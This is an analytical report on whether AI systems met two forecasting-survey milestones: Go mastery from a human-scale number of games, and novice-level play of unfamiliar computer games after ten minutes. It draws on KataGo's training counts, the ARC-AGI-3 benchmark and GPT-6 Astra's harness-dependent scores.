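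The work would suit a large laboratory. Twenty-minute runs take little compute, so a lab could try thousands of designs in a year, and it could collect novice scores for 57 games in a few weeks. The chance of success by mid-2026 was probably a little better than even if the novices were complete beginners, and probably lower if they had also practised for twenty minutes, because people improve quickly at the start. Both estimates are well below the 90% that one group of survey respondents gave for this date and closer to the other group's 40%.

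## Judging Go and unfamiliar games learned from a human amount of play

No Go program appears to have beaten the best players after training on only as many games as a human plays. KataGo, which used the fewest training games of any strong program with a known count, played 4.2 million games against itself, about 84 times as many as Lee Sedol had probably played in his life. The unfamiliar-game milestone is closer to being met. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra learned new puzzle games in fewer actions than a typical person, but nobody seems to have tested such a model on computer games picked at random.

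Both items limit how much a system may practise, and both compare it with people who already know a lot. A Go professional has learned from teachers and books, and someone new to a video game already knows what a ladder is for.

### How many games the Go programs played

The Go item requires a program to beat the best players after training on no more games than they have played themselves. Respondents answered about two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, so playing strength was no longer the obstacle. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, experts had thought grandmaster-level play was at least ten years away.

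AlphaGo began by learning to predict moves in recorded human games, then improved through self-play. Its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, and the independent program KataGo, used no human games. They repeat a loop:

1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, guided by a neural network that suggests good moves and estimates who will win.
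2. The network trains to predict the moves that the search preferred and the winner of each game.
3. The improved network guides the search in the next batch of games.

| Program | Human games studied | Self-play games | Self-play games divided by 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | 160,000 | About 100 million | 2,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017), three-day run | None | 4.9 million | 98 |
| AlphaZero (2017) | None | 21 million | 420 |
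| KataGo (2019) | None | 4.2 million | 84 |

The count of human games comes from *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*. AlphaGo's self-play total is the estimate AI Impacts gave respondents. DeepMind published the AlphaGo Zero figure in 2017. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) gives AlphaZero's count, and *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) gives KataGo's.

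Even without self-play, AlphaGo would have exceeded the limit, since the human games it studied were more than three times Lee's total.

There is good but indirect evidence that KataGo would beat top professionals in ordinary play. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), an earlier program, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. KataGo then won 60–64% of its games against ELF in three matches of 400 games each. It could still lose to an opponent who had looked for its weaknesses, since the 2022 paper is about programs trained to find them.

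### How strong is a program after 50,000 games?

No published test seems to show how well any program plays after about 50,000 games, on the full board or a smaller one. KataGo would have reached that number early in its training. Its main run lasted 19 days, and at the average rate it would have finished 50,000 games in about five and a half hours, while still using the smallest of its four networks, which it kept for roughly the first 18 hours.

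Wu also trained several versions for about two days each. They reached a strength similar to a human professional's, but the item requires beating the best professionals. He gives no game counts for these runs, but at the main run's average rate, two days would be about 440,000 games, nearly nine times the limit.

KataGo's count overstates how many games a program needs, because Wu was trying to save computing time rather than games. Deep search is slow, so KataGo searched deeply on only a quarter of its turns. It played the others quickly and left them out of the training data. This produced more games in the same computing time, and Wu found that training took 1.37 times as long without it.

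A lab trying to meet the milestone would instead search deeply on every turn and learn from all of them. KataGo's 241 million training positions average about 57 per game, which implies games of roughly 230 turns if it recorded a quarter of them. At that length, 50,000 games contain 11.5 million positions. KataGo used about 21 times as many positions, a much smaller gap than the 84-fold difference in games.

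The number of results is harder to increase, because each game has only one winner. KataGo learns more from each game partly by also predicting the final score and who will own each point on the board. If it misjudges one corner, it can learn that the mistake was there, not just that it lost. Without these extra predictions, training took 1.65 times as long. Nobody has shown that methods like this can make up the whole difference.

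### What counts as a game of Go

The item limits the number of games a program trains on, but a program can learn about Go in several ways, some of which may not involve a "game".

A strict judge should count every recorded human game in the training data. But Lee's total of 50,000 includes only games he played, and professionals also study other people's games. If the games the program studied count, a fair total for Lee would include the games he studied, and nobody seems to have estimated that total.

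In training, AlphaZero examined 800 continuations before each move, or about 184,000 positions over a 230-turn game. Professionals also read ahead, though they consider far fewer positions, and nobody would count those as extra games. The milestone's wording therefore allows unlimited search during a game.

*EfficientZero V2* (2024) explains that DeepMind's MuZero learns a model that predicts how a game will develop. When MuZero learned to play Go, its search used this model instead of being given the rules. A program like this could learn the rules from a few thousand real games and then play millions more inside its own model.

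Leaving imagined play out of the count was reasonable for Atari, because a program can learn how an Atari game behaves only by playing the real game. In Go, the rules are simple and complete, and in self-play the program is its own opponent, so it learns as much from a game in an accurate model as from one on a real board. If imagined games didn't count, AlphaZero could meet the limit by running its self-play inside a learned model. A judge should count every game the program plays through to the end, whether in a model or on a real board.

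This still leaves some cases unclear, because a program could search a line of play almost to the end of the game. The best solution is to report both the number of finished games and the number of positions examined.

Lee learned from teachers and books that condensed the experience of many earlier players. AlphaGo also had help, because its designers built in the rules and the method of searching ahead. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), a paper on fair comparisons between people and game programs, notes that AlphaGo couldn't learn either of these, as people can.

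The hardest case to judge is a program that learns from a stronger program. A lab could take 50,000 of KataGo's best games, with its evaluation of every position, and train a new network on them. That would satisfy the milestone's wording and might produce a very strong player, but it wouldn't show that a machine can learn Go from few games, because the knowledge would come from KataGo's millions of games.

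A defender could answer that people do the same. *Learning to Play* mentions that professionals now study AlphaGo's games for ideas, so today's best players also benefit from millions of games they never played. This is a fair point about professionals in 2026, but it is weaker for the survey's own example, Lee, who became a champion before any program was good enough to teach him. The survey's note contrasts AlphaGo's self-play with Lee's games, so respondents were probably picturing a program that learns to play well on its own. If so, a judge should add the teacher's games to the pupil's.

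### What the unfamiliar-game item requires

To meet the second item, a system must play a randomly selected computer game at novice level after less than ten minutes of play, but it may train on other games. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* shows that AI Impacts kept both this allowance and the Go item's figures for AlphaGo and Lee in the 2023 survey.

The permission matters because a program that starts from nothing has almost no chance of learning a complicated game in ten minutes, whereas a system that has already played thousands of games, or a general model trained on text and images, can begin with a good guess about what to do.

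Taken literally, the ten-minute limit applies only to play, so a model is allowed to have seen reviews, guides and videos of the game the judge picks. But a respondent who pictured a system facing a new game would probably object to one that had memorized the walkthrough. Judges can avoid this dispute by using games released after the model's training data ended.

The human standard is lower than it may appear, because a novice who has spent ten minutes with a flight simulator or a large strategy game will still be playing badly. The phrase "including difficult ones" therefore widens the range of games a system must handle, but the system needs to achieve very little on many of the hardest ones.

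### ARC-AGI-3

The best recent evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games built to test whether AI systems can learn something new. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo action and selecting a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. The player has to work out the controls and the goal without instructions.

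The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar pictures and resemblance to existing games, and relied only on basic ideas such as solid objects, shapes and gravity. To check that two games were really different, they looked at whether one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate programs. They also required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

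Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. Across 2,893 attempts, including those at games it later rejected, the median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes and the median successful attempt lasted 8.1 minutes. These times are close to the survey's ten-minute limit.

The score measures how few actions a system needs, including those it spends working out the rules. For each level,

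level score = (h / a)²

where h is the number of actions a typical successful person took and a is the number the system took. A system that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Beating the person earns a little extra, up to a cap. Later levels count for more, and an unsolved level earns nothing.

This standard is harder than the survey's because the human figure for each level leaves out everyone who failed it, and squaring the ratio sharply lowers slow learners' scores. The Foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people in ten finished each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester would score only 48% on the 25 public games. OpenAI benefits from a low human figure,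 but the estimate is consistent with the Foundation's rule for keeping games.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. Six months later, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reported two results for Astra on 55 hidden games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

### Why Astra has two scores

The scores differ because ARC Prize connected Astra to the games through two different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes a game's images to a model and sends the model's actions back to the game. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, but not its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the private reasoning from one action to the next and summarizes the conversation when it gets too long (OpenAI calls this compaction).

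ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out, Astra did much better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The adapter's best run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

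OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness then discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and adding compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

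Memory alone doesn't explain the progress, since Sol with both features still scored far below Astra with the same kind of help. TNW also warned against the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because Sol got that score in the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% in the same harness, which is still a very large improvement.

The higher score is the better one to use for the survey's item, because the item is about what a "system" can do and doesn't restrict its memory. A person playing a new game remembers what they were just thinking, so a harness that erases the model's earlier reasoning gives it a handicap that no novice has. The Standard score is more useful for comparing models from different companies, which is the reason ARC Prize gives for keeping it.

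An adapter would be a problem if it contained advice about the games. The Foundation found that a harness built by researchers at Duke University raised another model's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. The researchers had developed the harness on a few public games, and its strategies evidently suited some games better than others. However, keeping reasoning and summarizing long records are general features that OpenAI also uses in its ordinary products.

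With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. If a person takes about eight minutes to finish one of these games, Astra's actions would take very roughly four minutes at the same pace. That is well within the survey's limit if the model's thinking time doesn't count as game time, and it shouldn't count in a game where nothing moves between turns.

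ARC Prize worries that a company could inflate its score by training a model on thousands of similar games. This milestone explicitly permits training on other games, so such training would be a problem only if the hidden games themselves had leaked.

### Generalist agents and commercial games

ARC-AGI-3 leaves out most of what makes commercial games difficult, such as detailed three-dimensional worlds, long menus, complicated controls and enemies that attack while the player thinks. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, which plays three-dimensional games from video with a keyboard and mouse, handles some of these. The survey item allows practice on other games, and SIMA 2 can practise in some games and then enter others. But carrying out instructions such as finding an object or building something is different from playing a whole game as well as a novice does after ten minutes.

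General models have finished some commercial games. OpenAI lists several results for GPT-5.6 Sol that other people had shared or streamed:

- It beat Pokémon FireRed using only what was on the screen.
- It beat Slay the Spire, a card game, by operating a computer.
- It solved the first stages of Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which players change the rules.
- It completed a randomized daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2.

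The last result is the most relevant because the game came out after Sol's training data ended, so that data couldn't have included a guide to it. The data probably did include a great deal about the first Slay the Spire, though, and much of that would carry over. The item allows this, and many human novices would have the same advantage.

These examples show that a general model can play some long and complicated games. They are weak evidence about learning in ten minutes, since OpenAI doesn't report how much play each game took or compare the model with beginners, and Pokémon FireRed takes people many hours. People also tend to share successes, so a list of games that a model has beaten is little help in predicting which games it would fail.

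All four games pause until the player acts. In the browser games that Zhao and colleagues tested, GPT-6.1 Sol did worse when the game did not pause. Letting it write fast programs more than made up for this, but those were small games, and the test measured success at set tasks instead of comparing the model with novices.

### What a random draw would involve

None of these tests used a sample of computer games in general. The ARC Prize Foundation built games for its test and removed any that too few people could solve. The testers who used commercial games chose them individually, and the browser tests used short games. The standard Atari set began largely as a random sample, but only of games for one console.

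ARC-AGI-3 may be harder than an average game in one respect, because a model can't rely on conventions such as health bars and gold coins. It is easier in other respects, since a random draw of games would include many that need quick reactions.

A proper test could draw 50 games from the full catalog of a large online shop, all released after the model's training data ended. Judges would give several beginners ten minutes with each game, then compare their next few minutes of play with the model's. Many games have no score, so the judges would need to agree in advance on how to measure progress in each one.

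Fifty randomly drawn games would be enough for a useful answer. If a system matched the novices on all 50, we could be 95% confident that it would fail on no more than about 6% of the catalog. The item has no stated success rate that a system must reach. Success on nearly all of the sampled games would clearly be enough, but it's doubtful that barely half would be, given the words "including difficult ones".

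### What people bring to a new game

Comparisons of learning speed usually make machines look very slow. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* uses Frostbite, a game about building igloos, as its main example. The deep Q-network played for about 924 hours and scored less than 10% of what a professional tester scored after two hours. A later version came within 4% of the tester's score, but it also needed far more play than a person.

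Lake and colleagues discuss the objection that a person who tries Frostbite has already played other games and spent years among real objects, while the network starts with almost nothing. The two authors who tested themselves had also watched about two minutes of expert play on YouTube first. Some researchers even count evolution as a very long period of training whose results people inherit.

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this earlier knowledge helps. They built a simple game where the player climbs ladders, avoids enemies and spikes, picks up a key and reaches a door. They then changed how the game looked but kept the layout and the shortest solution the same. A separate group of 120 people played each version. The researchers told them to finish as quickly as possible but didn't explain the goal.

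| Version of the game | Average time to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes | 3.3 |
| Ladders look normal but need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes | 6 |
| Objects appear as plain colored blocks | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
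| Empty space is disguised, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
| Real objects are hidden among identical decoy blocks | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues are hidden at once | 20 minutes | 40 |

Hiding the cues made people about eleven times slower. The true effect is probably larger, because many people gave up on the last version and the researchers had to raise the pay. Knowing what a key looks like helped, but people relied more on the general idea that anything that stands out is worth visiting. Nearly everyone reached the key before the door in the original game, but only 42 of 120 did with plain blocks.

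The survey's ten-minute limit therefore suits people partly because designers make games for people. The average player needed twice that long to finish the version without cues.

Prior knowledge doesn't explain the whole gap between people and the programs of that time. Dubey and colleagues also tested a smaller game on people and on a reinforcement learning program designed to explore. People needed about 3,000 actions with normal pictures and 6,500 with disguised ones. The program needed about 4 million with either. Disguising the pictures therefore reduced the human advantage from roughly 1,300 times to 600 times. But even with disguised pictures, people could still use other knowledge, such as that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left.

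### Is a limit on play fair?

Critics can reasonably say that "a human amount of experience" is misleading when it counts only a person's last few minutes or games. On this view, a program that needs 100 hours to learn Frostbite from scratch may not be a worse learner than a person who needs 15 minutes but has 25 years of life experience to draw on.

Lake and colleagues accepted that people start with much more, and replied that this was their point. If people learn quickly because they already understand objects, causes and goals, then a machine needs something similar to learn as quickly. Their argument doesn't depend on whether people get this understanding from evolution or childhood. But they doubted that training ordinary neural networks on ever more data would be enough to produce it.

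Astra's results count against that doubt, at least for small grid games. A model trained on a huge amount of other material learned unfamiliar rules in fewer actions than people needed. Its notes recorded where objects were, what each control did and which steps should come next. This is much like the understanding Lake and colleagues had in mind. We don't know how much of its success came from general training and how much from practice on similar puzzles.

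The unfamiliar-game item largely avoids the fairness problem because both the system and the human can use whatever they have learned elsewhere, and both then get the same ten minutes. A system's lack of human life experience therefore doesn't excuse its failure.

Everyday knowledge probably helps a person less in Go than in Frostbite, since black and white stones don't look like anything with a known use. Teaching gives people a larger advantage in Go, but the milestone's wording allows a program to be taught too. A model could read every Go book and stay within the limit, as long as the recorded games in those books counted toward the total. The milestone tests whether a system can learn as much from each game as a professional does, so a limit on games is reasonable.

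### Could a laboratory have met either item by mid-2026?

The Go milestone is unmet on the demonstrated test, under both the strict and the loose reading. Every program that plays better than the best professionals appears to have exceeded the limit by a factor of more than 80, and even Wu's two-day versions probably exceeded it several times over.

Feasibility depends mostly on how much search is allowed. A top laboratory could spend far more computation on each position than Wu did, learn from every turn, and keep re-examining old games as the network improved. With no limit on search during a game, it had perhaps a 40% chance of beating the best players within a year on 50,000 games of self-play. If a judge limited search to roughly what a human can look ahead, the chance would be much lower. Copying a stronger program would make success likely, but allowing that would defeat the purpose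 of the item.

Levermore marked the unfamiliar-game milestone as unmet in February 2023, before any of the 2026 evidence existed. It is still unmet on the strict reading, because nobody has tried a random draw of games. The loose reading accepts a varied sample of unfamiliar games. ARC-AGI-3 provides such a sample for turn-based puzzles, where Astra is clearly better than a novice, but it has no games that require quick reactions or movement through a detailed world. A lenient judge could reasonably call the milestone partly met.

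A lab starting in mid-2026 would have had most of what it needed. Astra appeared within months, and other researchers had already shown that a model can write fast programs to play for it. The lab would still have needed to make this work in ten minutes on games with complicated controls. It probably had a better than even chance of matching novices on most randomly drawn games, and a lower chance of matching them on nearly all.
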